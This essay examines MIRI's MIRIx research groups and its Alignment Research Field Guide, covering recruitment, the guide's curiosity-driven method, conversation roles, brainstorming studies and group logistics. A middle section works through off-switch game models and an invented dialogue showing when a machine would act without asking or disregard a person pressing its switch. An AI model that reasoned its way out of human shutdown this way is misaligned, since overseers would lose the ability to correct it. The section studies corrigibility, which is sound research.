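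The figure of one in eight is probably too low. MIRI listed only the participants' institutions for four more workshops, held in May and June 2016. The Australian National University is on all four lists, so Everitt may have attended. Two of the lists for 2017 are identical, which suggests that MIRI copied one by mistake. The count also leaves out the summer fellows programme, so it misses Mikulik.

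Even a better count wouldn't show what the groups contributed. Someone who offers to run a reading group on Löb's theorem is already unusually interested in MIRI's work, and might have gone to Berkeley anyway. Möhn applied without any apparent help from a group. MIRI could also have chosen Kosoy as a contact because it already knew her from the workshop. Nobody seems to have compared the organisers with equally keen people who never started a group, which would be necessary to separate the groups' effect from the organisers' own interest.

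The contacts on a list from 2024 may also be the wrong people to count. Four of the six people who wrote the Los Angeles group's first Benford paper went to MIRI's introductory workshops in May and June 2015, but neither they nor Eisenstat are on that list. By November 2017 Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat, who had all started groups by early 2015, were on MIRI's research staff. In 2018 MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists and programmers, with all expenses paid, and by the following May it reported one full-time hire, four interns and about ten good prospects from them. MIRIx looks like reasonable value for money by comparison, even if the groups deserve only part of the credit for the three researchers who joined MIRI.

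By then, though, MIRI was recruiting mainly in other ways. It spent about $170,000 on nine research interns in 2018 and was looking for engineers as well as mathematicians. In its review of that year, MIRI described the workshops, the fellows programme, the internships and two retraining grants as ways to increase the amount of alignment research in the world, but did not mention MIRIx. Even so, its researchers originally wrote the guide for the MIRIx groups.

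## The guide's method: start from your own questions

Abram Demski posted the *Alignment Research Field Guide* on LessWrong in March 2019, signed by the MIRI research team. By then, outside groups had been meeting for almost five years with little guidance beyond MIRI's papers and occasional tips. MIRI said the advice came from its "experience of what tends to make a research group succeed or fail", and offered it both to the groups and to anyone who wanted to get into alignment research. Most of the guide is about running a group, but it opens with two arguments for starting one, followed by a research method that people can also use alone.

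### Two arguments for taking part

MIRI begins by noting that dozens or even hundreds of people much like the reader will read the same document and reason about it similarly. It recommends asking which policy would do the most good if all of them followed it, and what that policy implies for the reader's own case. This resembles the updateless decision theory that interested the Tel Aviv group, because the reader chooses a policy rather than a single act. MIRI adds that readers shouldn't feel they are deciding for everybody, since guilt might then push them into a bad choice. Instead, they should imagine being in charge of all these people and ask what they would want someone in their own circumstances to do. For example, a reader with a new baby and no taste for logic can decide that the best policy excuses such people.

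For many choices this makes no difference. Suppose 200 readers could each start a group, and each group has a 1% chance of finding something useful. A reader who chooses for all 200 can expect two useful results instead of a 1% chance of one, but the groups take up 200 times as many evenings, so the trade-off is the same. The argument matters only when the value of one person's choice depends on what the others do. If five people in a city would each join a group but are all waiting for someone else to start it, they would do better with a policy of going first. Similarly, a hundred groups that would all pick the same problem would do better with a policy of spreading out. So the argument is useful for encouraging hesitant organisers and variety in research. It doesn't help decide whether the groups are worth having at all, because that depends on each group's chance of finding something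 useful, which MIRI doesn't estimate.

MIRI then asks readers to imagine moving a solid iron cube, one metre on each side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds and an average person can lift about 100. Moving it would take about 150 people, but only about ten can fit around it. MIRI sees the groups as a way to increase the "surface area" of the alignment problem. It didn't want to become the bottleneck or the authority on how people should think about embedded agency, its name for the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. It hoped readers would help solve the problem and "not just follow directions or read what's already been written".

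The image fits MIRI better in 2018, when its fellows programme turned most applicants away, than in 2014, when it had too few people to do the work. If places are scarce, it makes sense to encourage people to work elsewhere. But everyone in the story can lift 100 pounds, whereas MIRI had found that people new to its problems could contribute little even at its own workshops. A group in another city gives them somewhere to work, but it doesn't make them more capable unless they can teach one another. It also makes room for more people to help only if its members think about something that MIRI's researchers don't, and a group that reads MIRI's papers and attempts the problems listed at the end isn't doing that. The cube is therefore an argument for groups that find their own questions, and much of the guide's first chapter is about how to do that.

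### How the guide answers intimidation

MIRI says it sometimes hears from people who think even a summer internship is too short for meaningful progress, and who wonder how anyone could do real research in an afternoon. It replies, in the manner of the Greek philosopher Zeno, that if you can't make progress in five minutes, you can't make it in a million years either.

That is true only if better understanding counts as progress. Nearly all the Los Angeles group's afternoons on the Benford test produced no finished algorithm, but the members presumably learned something from each failure. MIRI accepts this, and says that meaningful progress seems very difficult if you measure yourself by external standards and much easier if your own taste drives you. But a group can satisfy its own taste for years without finding out that it is making no progress.

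MIRI blames the worry on a "study, then contribute" picture of research, in which you learn what others have worked out before trying to add to it. There is always more to learn, and it is hard to know in advance how much you need. People who feel like impostors can go on preparing forever or rely too much on established researchers. MIRI recommends "throwing out the whole question of authority". It advises readers to follow whatever seems alive and interesting, and to go back to papers and proofs when a question requires it. They should ask "What are my questions in this field?" rather than "What are the open questions in this field?"

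This was a change from MIRI's earlier advice. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, which MIRI had only lightly updated since 2015, Soares told aspiring researchers to learn the basics of subjects such as set theory, computability and probability, then study one research topic in depth before trying to contribute. The fastest way to start, he wrote, was to read MIRI's research forum, "note the open problems people are working on, and solve one". But he also warned against grinding through material for its own sake and told readers to drop any topic that bored them, so the two guides differ less than they seem to. In March 2019 MIRI added a note to the top of the older guide that sent newcomers to the new one for general advice, but kept the reading lists for people who wanted to go further into a subject. The older approach had worked for at least one person, Sam Eisenstat, who went from planning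 textbook reading for the Waterloo group to a research post at MIRI.

MIRI thinks people who only read papers are assuming that someone else knows what they need to know, though it doesn't object to reading itself. It wants them to keep track of what they can and can't do themselves, and what they would have to be able to do to solve the problem. It also advises them to write down their first five ideas, even if they are sure all five are wrong, then try to make the ideas work and see where they fail.

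Advice to think for yourself can also intimidate people. *Part 2* is a newcomer's self-described rant about research culture on LessWrong, written after joining an alignment programme. The writer had taken various remarks, including one by Yudkowsky about working things out from nothing, to mean that one should sit down and think of a way to align a superintelligence, and ended up "doing nothing or something just tangentially related". Watching alignment researchers at work helped, because they relied heavily on earlier results and tried to improve on them. The post isn't about the guide, and MIRI asks for something much easier than a complete solution. Still, a reader who is told to set authority aside and then finds no questions of their own could get stuck in the same way.

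### The four steps

MIRI offers a procedure for practising this kind of research, alone or in a group, and warns that no procedure suits everyone.

1. **Write a list of questions.** In a group, the list goes on a whiteboard. It should contain things that people are confused about or don't know how to do, and half-formed ideas are welcome too. Anyone who can't think of a question should say, "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem", and explain the solution until they get stuck.
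2. **Choose the question that feels most interesting.** A group of more than three can split up and agree on a time to compare notes. The list stays where everyone can see it, in case the conversation dries up.
3. **Clarify your curiosity.** The person who proposed the question explains what they want and what they think might be possible. Someone working alone can write down everything that might be relevant without worrying whether it is true, then go back and turn it into claims that are definitely true or false.
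4. **Keep clarifying.** The group states smaller questions and bolder claims, informally at first and then with more rigour. If it arrives at a mathematical result that captures something interesting, or just a precise question, someone should write it up properly.

The trick in the first step works because the speaker finds a question at the point where their explanation breaks down. The question is bound to be their own, since it marks the limit of what they understand.

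The third step is the most demanding. Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page on a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment, gives a good reason to insist on it. If someone states an idea precisely enough for others to derive its consequences, they can find the flaw now and agree that it is one, instead of waiting 20 years to see what happens. Otherwise the discussion never gets beyond "does not / does too". The page also suggests looking for a clear flaw in a proposal that others are already criticising, since most proposals in alignment theory fail. That is probably easier than starting from scratch, but it means starting from someone else's idea.

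For the fourth step, MIRI tells readers to notice when their curiosity rises and falls, and not to cover everything out of duty. They should look for the simplest case that still confuses them. They should also let themselves play and follow mathematical puzzles that seem irrelevant, because some will turn out to matter and working on the others makes people better at research. The Benford test was a small stand-in problem of this kind, though Garrabrant chose it because it bore on a larger one.

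MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last post in Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency, appeared four months before the guide and gives a fuller defence of working from curiosity. It argues that someone who thinks about a problem only as a means to safe AI will want firm conclusions early and may rely on shaky premises to get them, while curiosity leads people to examine what confuses them and recheck their assumptions. But the post recommends this attitude only "at times", and its author wrote that curiosity wasn't the ultimate reason for choosing these research directions. In the guide, interest decides both which question to take up and how long to stay with it.

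### An afternoon on the off switch

Suppose three people meet in a living room with a whiteboard. For the first step, they write down whatever puzzles them about AI, including "How could you tell what a machine wants?" and "When should a machine let a person switch it off?" For the second, they choose the off-switch question because they have already started arguing about it. One thinks the answer is obviously "always". Another disagrees because they wouldn't want an autopilot to let a drunk passenger switch it off.

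Neither claim is true or false yet, because nobody has said what the machine is for or what else it could do. In the third step the three agree that the machine wants whatever is good for the person, but isn't sure whether its plan is good. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the plan and letting the person choose between allowing it and switching the machine off. They make up some numbers. The plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being off is worth 0. They can now write two lines:

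- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching off: 0

The value of deferring depends on the person, so for the fourth step they take the simplest case, a person who is always right. This person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad:

- Deferring to someone who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

In this case "always" was correct. The drunk passenger is the next simplest case. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e:

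- Deferring to someone with error rate e: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4, so the machine should let the person decide if the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. Otherwise, it does better by acting.

Someone notices that 0.4 is also the probability that the plan is bad. The numbers match because a machine that acts without asking is wrong 40% of the time, so when a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, it should ask anyone who is wrong less often than that. By the same reasoning, a machine that is 99% sure of its plan should defer only to people who are wrong less than 1% of the time, which is worrying if the machine is overconfident. The three then try a bad plan that loses 100 instead of 10. Acting is now worth −34, so the machine would do better to switch itself off. Deferring is worth 6 − 46e, which beats switching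 off only if the person's error rate, e, is below about 13%.

The example takes its three options from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which proves that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the machine has the same goals as the person and the person always chooses correctly. Deferring is strictly better if the machine is also uncertain whether the plan is good or bad. It is worse in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can tell quite well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The paper assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which is more realistic than assuming the same error rate for every decision.

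At least one real MIRIx workshop led to work on this question. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the machine to have any beliefs and the person to make any pattern of mistakes. It shows that the machine's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each case. With the numbers from the living room, the paper's formula for deferring gives 6 − 10e.

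Wängberg and colleagues write that the paper "grew out of a MIRIx workshop", and name three other people who attended. Tom Everitt, the contact for the Canberra group, is one of the five authors, and two more were at his university, so the workshop was probably the Canberra group's. If so, the group left a published result as well as an entry on MIRI's list. The paper is only partly a success for the guide's method. It came out two years before the guide, and it starts from a published model and removes assumptions that Wängberg and colleagues considered unrealistic, which means someone involved had already read earlier research.

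The question also leads further than one afternoon. Both papers assume that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and keep a perfectly rational person. In their example, a machine has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the machine knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, with these values if the code runs:

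| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best by saying yes only on the new version, for an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 if the machine asks only about code for the new version, which could crash the computer, and runs code for the old version without asking, since the worst result there is a small loss. So a machine whose only goal is the person's good can have a reason to act without asking, even if the person never reasons badly. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

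*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem as designing agents that shut down "in circumstances *C*" when someone asks them to, but still leaves *C* unspecified. The three people in the living room were more or less trying to work out what belongs in *C*.

The example makes the method look better than it is, because its question has a known and tidy answer, and most questions that real groups work on don't. The three could also have found the 2016 paper in a few minutes with a search engine. But by working out the answer themselves, they learned where the 40% comes from and which assumptions it depends on, so if they read the paper next, they will probably see what to doubt in it. That understanding is worth spending an afternoon on, but not six months.

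### Whether interest is enough

Adam Shimi, who was already doing alignment research, reviewed the guide in a comment under it. He knew many people who felt obliged to understand everything before they played with a question, and he thought this chapter was what they needed. He mildly objected, though, to the advice to follow your curiosity, because he believed you can check how promising an idea is for alignment. He conceded that MIRI was writing for would-be researchers "stifled by their internal editor", and that it made sense to push them towards exploring.

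His concession applies better to a group's first few meetings than to its second year. None of the four steps has a group ask whether its question still has anything to do with alignment, and people who are no longer afraid of research don't need to be protected from asking. Asking needn't spoil the afternoon either. The three people in the living room could have discussed over dinner whether their answer would hold for the machines people worry about, which may know far more than their operators. Garber and colleagues showed that it wouldn't, so the discussion would have given the group a better question for its next meeting.

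MIRI also expected people who start from their own questions to ask different ones. It didn't want "a hundred bright minds all asking the exact same questions". But johnswentworth (2022), in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning begin by suggesting some way to train an AI to help with aligning AI. Another researcher replied that these are reasonable research topics, just too big to count as ideas. If the guess is even roughly right, a hundred people thinking independently could still end up working on the same few ideas. Some of them would have to read what the others had tried to find different ones.

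Correction by experts also has a drawback. Radford Neal, commenting on the post, worried that newcomers who hear an experienced person dismiss one idea after another will get used to accepting the dismissals, some of which may be wrong. johnswentworth replied that newcomers should learn to look for the flaws in their own plans, preferably with a group of peers whose judgement they won't hesitate to question. A MIRIx group could do that well if its members knew enough to find the flaws.

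In January 2019, two months before the guide came out, Michaël Trazzi held a meetup in Paris about training AI systems from human preferences. He had sorted the material by difficulty, from a podcast to research papers. The guests included a doctoral student in economics, someone with a doctorate in computer science, and a teenager who had competed in international programming olympiads, but none of them could describe the basic structure of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by taking actions in an environment and receiving rewards. Partway through a monologue, Trazzi realised that they didn't know enough to ask him an interesting question.

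Trazzi gave up on the topic and told the teenager about applying to MIRI's summer fellows programme. He then brought up a question from his own interview: if you were the only alignment researcher left on Earth, and you weren't allowed to convince anyone to join you, what would you do? Everyone became excited. The teenager took the marker and began to work out an answer, using one probability that AI researchers would solve the problem without him and another that his own contribution would do harm. According to Trazzi, the polite gathering became his most interesting discussion of the year.

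Trazzi hadn't seen the guide at the time, so this can't count as a test of it. He told the story because the guide reminded him of it. He also posed the new question himself, taking it from his interviewer, whereas MIRI would have had the guests write down their own. There is no sign that the guests learned more about reinforcement learning that evening, but the change of question did get someone other than the organiser to think aloud at the whiteboard. Trazzi calls the teenager a "transmitter", the guide's word for the person trying to get an idea across.

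## The guide's model of a research conversation

MIRI found that its own research conversations went better when they were mainly between two people. Others can take part, but in any five-minute stretch two people should do most of the talking. One of them, the transmitter, is trying to convey a question, a chain of reasoning, or some background that the others need before they can go on. The other, the receiver, is trying to understand it. Everyone else is the audience and should probably speak less than a tenth of the words.

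This lets the transmitter explain things to one person. MIRI thinks a conversation usually gets worse if four or five people all have to follow everything. The roles can change at any time. Someone in the audience may interrupt with a thought and become the new transmitter or receiver, and one of the first two then drops out.

In a comment on the guide, Michaël Trazzi recalled seeing Abram Demski act as receiver for "Vlad" in a conversation about "optimizers" at the Human-Aligned AI Summer School. Vlad was probably Vladimir Mikulik of the Oxford group, who co-wrote the paper on trained models that are themselves optimizers.

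### What each person does

The receiver has the most to do. This includes repeating the idea in different words, so that the transmitter can tell which parts the receiver understood, and writing it on the whiteboard as formally as possible for the transmitter to correct. MIRI finds it helpful to write down precise data types, meaning what kind of thing each term stands for. If the transmitter mentions "the machine's goal", for example, the receiver can ask whether that is one desired outcome or a ranking of all possible outcomes.

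Receivers can easily mistake a new idea for one they already know, so MIRI tells them to think of at least two interpretations and ask a question that would distinguish between them. It also tells them to speak up when they are confused instead of nodding along, because the point is to get the idea out in detail.

Receivers should also look for implications by asking questions like "Would that mean that X?" These questions show the transmitter that the receiver sees how good the idea would be if it worked, and they test whether the receiver has understood it. If an implication is absurd, the two may have made a mistake earlier in the conversation.

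Even if the transmitter says something with a fatal flaw, the receiver should assume there is something interesting behind it and help find the intuition that led to it. Criticism comes later, once there is a firm proposal that seems to make sense. The receiver can then try to make it fail.

When nobody has any ideas, MIRI recommends "white-hat trolling", in which someone plays "a mischievous Socrates", asking about seemingly basic things and trying to show that nobody's opinions make sense. The troll can also defend an absurd position. MIRI counts this person as a receiver, presumably because the aim is to draw an idea out of someone else.

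Transmitters have more freedom. They can make "totally fake" claims as long as they stay in touch with their intuitions, and it may help to begin with "everything I'm about to say is totally wrong, but". They should steer towards what interests them most instead of trying to perform, and they don't have to answer the receiver's questions.

The audience watches both of them for misunderstandings. The two may be talking past each other, or they may agree that something makes sense when neither understands it. The second problem is especially hard for the speakers to notice.

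### An invented example

The following conversation is an invented illustration. The three people who worked on the off-switch question, here called Ruth, Karim and Joan, are back from dinner. They are still worried that a very confident machine would overrule almost anyone, but nobody knows what to do about it.

Joan starts trolling by saying that governments should ban off switches, because tired people press them by mistake. Ruth answers that someone who presses the switch may have noticed something the machine missed. This gives Ruth an idea, and she becomes the transmitter, with Karim as the receiver and Joan as the audience.

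"This is totally wrong," says Ruth, "but a machine should never be surer of itself than the person holding the switch." Karim restates the idea as "the machine should be less sure of its plans", though he could end the discussion by bringing up the toddler in the self-driving car. Ruth says that's only part of it. Karim can think of two things she might mean. Engineers could limit how confident the machine ever gets, or the machine could become less confident when somebody tries to stop it. He asks how sure the machine may be before anyone has reacted. "As sure as it likes," says Ruth, so she doesn't mean a limit.

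Karim writes this down. The machine thinks its plan is good with probability p, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. If the person says "stop", the probability that the plan is good becomes:

p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

Karim tries an example. If the machine is 99% sure and the person is wrong 10% of the time, the person's objection only lowers the machine's confidence to about 92%. "Would that mean it just carries on?" he asks. Ruth doesn't like that. He also wonders how anyone would measure e, but she says she doesn't want to think about that right now, and he drops it.

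Joan now speaks for the first time in several minutes. She thinks they mean different things by "sure". Karim is assuming that 99% of the plans the machine is 99% sure of are good, while Ruth seems to doubt that the machine's number means anything. Ruth realises that this was what bothered her all along. She suggests that the machine should start with a 20% chance that its confidence is worthless, in which case only half of its plans are good. Karim works it out:

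- Before the objection: 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892
- After the objection: 0.892 × 0.1 / (0.892 × 0.1 + 0.108 × 0.9) ≈ 0.48

If a bad plan loses as much as a good one gains, the machine should now stop.

The idea is now clear enough to criticize. Karim asks what happens after the machine has carried out ten plans successfully. If its confidence were worthless, that would happen only about once in a thousand times, so the 20% chance falls to less than 0.1% and the machine goes back to ignoring people. Ruth replies that ten successes in familiar situations may say little about an unfamiliar one. They add to the whiteboard the question of how long a machine that keeps being right should go on doubting itself.

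Karim couldn't have made this criticism at the start, because it depends on a number Ruth hadn't thought of yet. If he had attacked her first sentence, he would only have shown that it was false, which she had already said.

### Waiting to speak

No study seems to have tested MIRI's model. MIRI based it on its own experience and called its advice on social dynamics "half-baked" and "true in spirit but false in detail". Adam Shimi thought the model was the most useful part of the guide for full-time researchers like him, and was convinced he had been using it intuitively for years. His view is encouraging, but neither he nor MIRI compared the model with another way of talking.

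The closest experiments are about brainstorming, in which people try to list as many ideas as possible. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised it, claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that tested this by comparing groups with the same number of people working alone, whose ideas were pooled and duplicates removed. The groups produced fewer ideas in all 17 experiments with groups of three or more, but in only one of the five with pairs.

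To find out why, Diehl and Stroebe gave 60 psychology students 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some worked in groups of four and some alone. Others sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when any of the other three members of their group was talking. Some of these students had to wait until nobody else was speaking, while the rest could ignore the lights.

| How the four people worked | Average number of different ideas |
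|---|---|
| Together in one room | 55.67 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns and hearing each other | 37.67 |
| In separate rooms, taking turns without hearing each other | 45.67 |
| In separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 102.67 |
| Alone, without lights | 106.00 |

There were only three sets of four people in each condition, but the gap between those who had to wait and those who didn't was very large. Hearing other people's ideas made no significant difference. The groups didn't run out of time either, since the ordinary groups talked for only 73% of it. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that waiting may keep people from developing new thoughts, because they can hold only a few ideas in memory at once. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later investigated this explanation in *Production blocking and idea generation*. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades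 of research, also identifies turn-taking as a major cause of the loss.

In MIRI's model, the transmitter can speak whenever they have an idea, but the audience mostly has to wait. Waiting is a serious drawback when everyone has ideas of their own, as they should when the group is writing its list of questions. It matters less when they are all developing one person's idea. Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people think of ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. A MIRIx group could do this by having everyone silently write down questions before anything goes on the whiteboard, a step that MIRI doesn't mention. *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations* (2018) recommends sharing ideas electronically, partly because people can then enter them as they occur.

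Small groups may talk in pairs without being told to. For *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (2000), Fay, Garrod and Carletta had 150 students discuss a case of plagiarism in groups of five or ten. They counted how often one person spoke, another replied and the first spoke again. This happened 42.2% of the time in groups of five, compared with 17% expected by chance. In groups of ten, it happened 29.4% of the time, and the discussions were more like a series of speeches.

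Students also ranked 13 issues by how important they had been in the discussion. In groups of five, they agreed most with the people they had exchanged the most turns with, and in groups of ten, with whoever had talked the most. Fay and colleagues then played the recordings to 100 other people. Those who heard a group of five agreed less with each other about what had mattered than those who heard a group of ten, probably because speakers in small groups adapt what they say to the person they are talking to.

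That is what MIRI wants transmitters to do, but it makes the audience's job harder. Audience members are supposed to notice when the other two misunderstand each other, even though the explanation is not meant for them and they can rarely ask for a better one. They are still better off than people listening to a recording, because they can interrupt. With four people, though, two separate conversations might be a better use of everyone's time than one conversation with two observers.

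### When to criticise

Osborn told brainstormers not to criticise at all. Another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments suggests why that might help. Students working alone came up with about 47 ideas per topic on average, but only about 26 when they believed that judges were listening or that psychology classes would see a video of them. But in a later experiment, this kind of pressure didn't explain why groups did worse than individuals.

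Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested the ban directly in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*. They asked 91 groups of five students in the United States and France, with one member of each group only taking notes, for ways to reduce traffic congestion. Groups with no special instructions averaged 17.9 ideas in 20 minutes. Groups told not to criticise averaged 21.2, and groups told to debate and even criticise averaged 23.1. The difference between the last two could be chance, but the groups told to debate came out slightly ahead once the researchers added ideas that people wrote down afterwards. The researchers counted the ideas but did not rate their quality.

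It probably matters whether people feel they are on the same side. *Cooperative Criticism* (2021), by Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta, describes an experiment with 100 brainstorming sessions about a controversial building project near Boston. Some groups only had to produce ideas, all of which would go to the planning committee, while others also had to choose their best one. According to Walsh's *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?*, encouraging criticism in the groups that didn't have to choose led to 16% more ideas, which outside observers rated 17% more creative. In the groups that had to choose, it led to 16% fewer ideas, rated 23% less creative.

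Curhan describes a follow-up in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*. Participants played union members negotiating with management, and everyone heard the same criticism of their ideas: "That idea doesn't make any sense." They took it constructively and became more creative when it came from a fellow union member, but not when from management.

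Members of a MIRIx group presumably share a goal, so criticism should do them little harm and may help. But under MIRI's method they pick one question from the list, which puts them in competition for a while. They may do better to hold back criticism until they have chosen.

These experiments don't test MIRI's rule, which is to wait to criticise an idea until it is clear, because the ideas in them are clear almost immediately. Everyone understands "build more bus lanes" as soon as someone says it, while Ruth needed help to find out what she meant. Listing ideas resembles the first step of MIRI's method, where a group collects questions, but is much less relevant to the hour the group then spends on one of them. One precise definition may be worth more than fifty suggestions, and a mathematical argument can be wrong. A proper test would give groups the same open-ended problem, tell some to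 criticise immediately and others to wait until an idea is clear, and have experts judge the results.

The reason to doubt trolling is somewhat better. Nemeth and colleagues say that in their earlier experiments, people who played devil's advocate stimulated less creative thought than people who really disagreed. So if someone in the group does disagree, the others should hear from them first. MIRI recommends trolling mainly for stalled conversations, when even fake disagreement may be better than silence.

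### Talking one-on-one

A commenter from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which studies consciousness, was pleased that others had independently arrived at the transmitter and receiver model, and added that groups seem to work better when all members communicate about equally with each other. QRI therefore scheduled regular one-on-one talks between its members, usually by video, and made it easy to ask for extra ones. These talks were meant to let two people clear up misunderstandings and find each other's blind spots in private, so that group conversations would go more smoothly afterwards.

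Short calls between every pair of members would make up for one weakness of MIRI's model, because someone who spends the whole meeting in the audience can be a transmitter later in the week. But the calls take a lot of time as groups grow. Four people make six pairs, six make 15, and ten make 45. A group that meets once a month could manage six short calls between meetings, but hardly 45.

*The Pros and Cons of Dyadic Conversations in Small Groups* (Swaab, Diermeier and colleagues, 2008) provides some support for private conversations. In two studies, giving members the chance to talk in pairs made groups more open to disagreement and to information that only one person had. This helped with problem-solving, which is closer to what a MIRIx group does, but hurt in competitive negotiations.

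The evidence for equal communication is weaker. *High-performing teams* (2024) reports no significant link between uneven turn-taking and how well groups did on a set of tests (r = 0.19, p = 0.33). With only about 29 groups, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. It also measured turns during the tests, while QRI's advice is about who talks to whom over weeks or months. A group could follow that advice and still have two people do nearly all the talking in any one meeting.

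## The guide's rules for starting and keeping a group

MIRI also gives detailed instructions for bringing a group together. Very little of this advice is specific to alignment. A LessWrong moderator featured the post partly as a general guide to setting up local research groups, and one reviewer complained that MIRI should have framed it that way.

### Start with two or three people

MIRI tells a founder to find one or two partners and to try doing research with them once or a few times. Two or three people can settle on a tone and a direction fairly easily, while a larger group would have to negotiate them. The founders should also choose a schedule that suits them. They can meet weekly, every two weeks or monthly, for anything from an hour to a whole day. Finding a time that suits everyone can be impossible, and moving every meeting to try to find one puts people off.

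If the founders enjoy working together, they advertise a "large" meeting, by which MIRI means three to six new people. The founders then make up between a quarter and half of those present, enough to show the others by example how the group works. The group needs a private, quiet room with comfortable seats, tables and whiteboards. Universities and public libraries often have one, but a living room will do if there are few interruptions. Easels with paper pads can replace the whiteboards, but MIRI's method is hard to follow without something to write on.

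MIRI thinks people almost always spend too little on food. It says they settle on ten dollars' worth of chips, when they should ask what they would pay for a 15% increase in the group's ability to think, its mood and its satisfaction with the event. If six people meet for four hours, they have 24 hours of thinking time, and a 15% increase adds 3.6 hours. At $15 an hour, that is worth $54. The group might not have to pay for the food itself, since MIRI repeated its offer to help with basic expenses when it announced the guide.

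The result depends entirely on the 15%, for which MIRI gives no evidence. If better food improved the group's thinking by only 2%, it would be worth about $7, and chips would be enough. But hungry people may also go home early or not come back. Michaël Trazzi, who ran the Paris meetup, agreed that $10 of chips is not enough for four hungry men between seven and nine in the evening. MIRI also recommends healthy snacks, because it believes junk food makes people think worse later. For longer meetings, it recommends a proper meal, which also serves as a break.

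At the first large meeting, the group formally elects a president. MIRI expects the president often won't do much, but finds it extremely useful for one person to have the "moral authority" to set agendas, choose between good options and keep the group on track. At the same meeting or a few meetings later, the group can also elect a secretary and someone to handle food and rooms.

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) gives a better argument for having officers. Jo Freeman was writing about the women's liberation movement, where many groups refused any formal structure. She argued that such groups have an informal structure anyway, in which a few friends make the decisions and the others don't know how those decisions are made. People with full-time jobs lose most, because they have no time to befriend the right people. That would apply to most members of a group that meets in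 its free time. The essay also supports MIRI's advice on size. Freeman thought that a group working closely on a task could include only about five people, or 10 to 15 if it consisted of smaller groups with overlapping members.

The timing of the election is odd, though. Up to three quarters of the voters may have arrived an hour earlier, and they will presumably vote for whoever invited them. They could make a real choice after three or four meetings.

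### The meeting cycle

MIRI suggests the following structure for a meeting:

1. Everyone lists questions, topics and confusions, and someone writes them where all can see.
2. People offer to start groups on the topics that excite them, and the meeting splits up.
3. The groups talk for 45 minutes.
4. Everyone comes back together and spends a few minutes on what happened in each group.
5. They take a break of five or ten minutes.
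6. They add new questions to the list and start again.

If the list takes ten minutes, one round lasts a little over an hour, so three fit in an afternoon. The break matters because MIRI wants people to walk around every hour, which they tend to forget to do when a conversation is going well. Splitting up helps most when more than four people come, and it also reduces the time people spend just listening.

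Not every meeting should follow this pattern, and some can consist of presentations or of writing proofs or essays. But fewer than half of a group's meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, should centre on existing material. The Waterloo group's plan for two reading meetings in a row would have exceeded both limits. MIRI doesn't say where the numbers come from, and they seem too low for beginners who can't yet follow the papers. They make more sense as a warning to a group that has spent a year reading without trying anything itself.

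A group can also stay near one subject for six months or a year, so that its knowledge builds up, while keeping perhaps every third meeting for something else. This may prevent a problem Freeman described, in which groups without a specific task stay together for the sake of it and members turn to controlling one another. Between meetings, MIRI recommends keeping minutes in a permanent place and emailing everyone the questions people intend to think about. Choosing the next meeting's leaders in advance gives them a reason to prepare and show up. The commenter from QRI preferred the messaging program Slack to shared documents for tracking references, partly because links posted there feel like discoveries rather than homework.

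MIRI advises members to confirm the date of the next meeting before they leave, and says this improves attendance even if the schedule never changes. Members should feel free to skip a meeting now and then, as long as there is "something like 70-90% consistency in the group". In a group of six, that would mean four or five people at most meetings. Continuity suffers quickly below that level. If two members each come to 80% of meetings, and their absences are unrelated, both will be there 64% of the time. If each comes to only half, the minimum in one of MIRI's sample membership rules, both will be there 25% of the time, which makes it hard to work on a question together.

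### Who gets to join

MIRI advises groups to distinguish clearly between visitors and full members. Turning someone away is awkward, but MIRI thinks it is even more awkward to wreck the whole group because you were too shy to protect it. One or more known people should decide who becomes a member, and they don't have to explain their decisions. If the others can't trust their judgement without an explanation, someone else should decide. MIRI tells groups to trust their instincts and not to invite anyone who seems a poor match for the "vibe". It also suggests interviews or multiple recommendations, because a formal process makes turning people away feel fairer. New members might sign a pledge, for instance to keep discussions confidential, but only if the group is willing to enforce it.

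New people should join one or two at a time and have plenty of time to get used to the group. A single newcomer to a group of six can learn from all six members how the group works, but ten newcomers would outnumber the members and learn mainly from each other.

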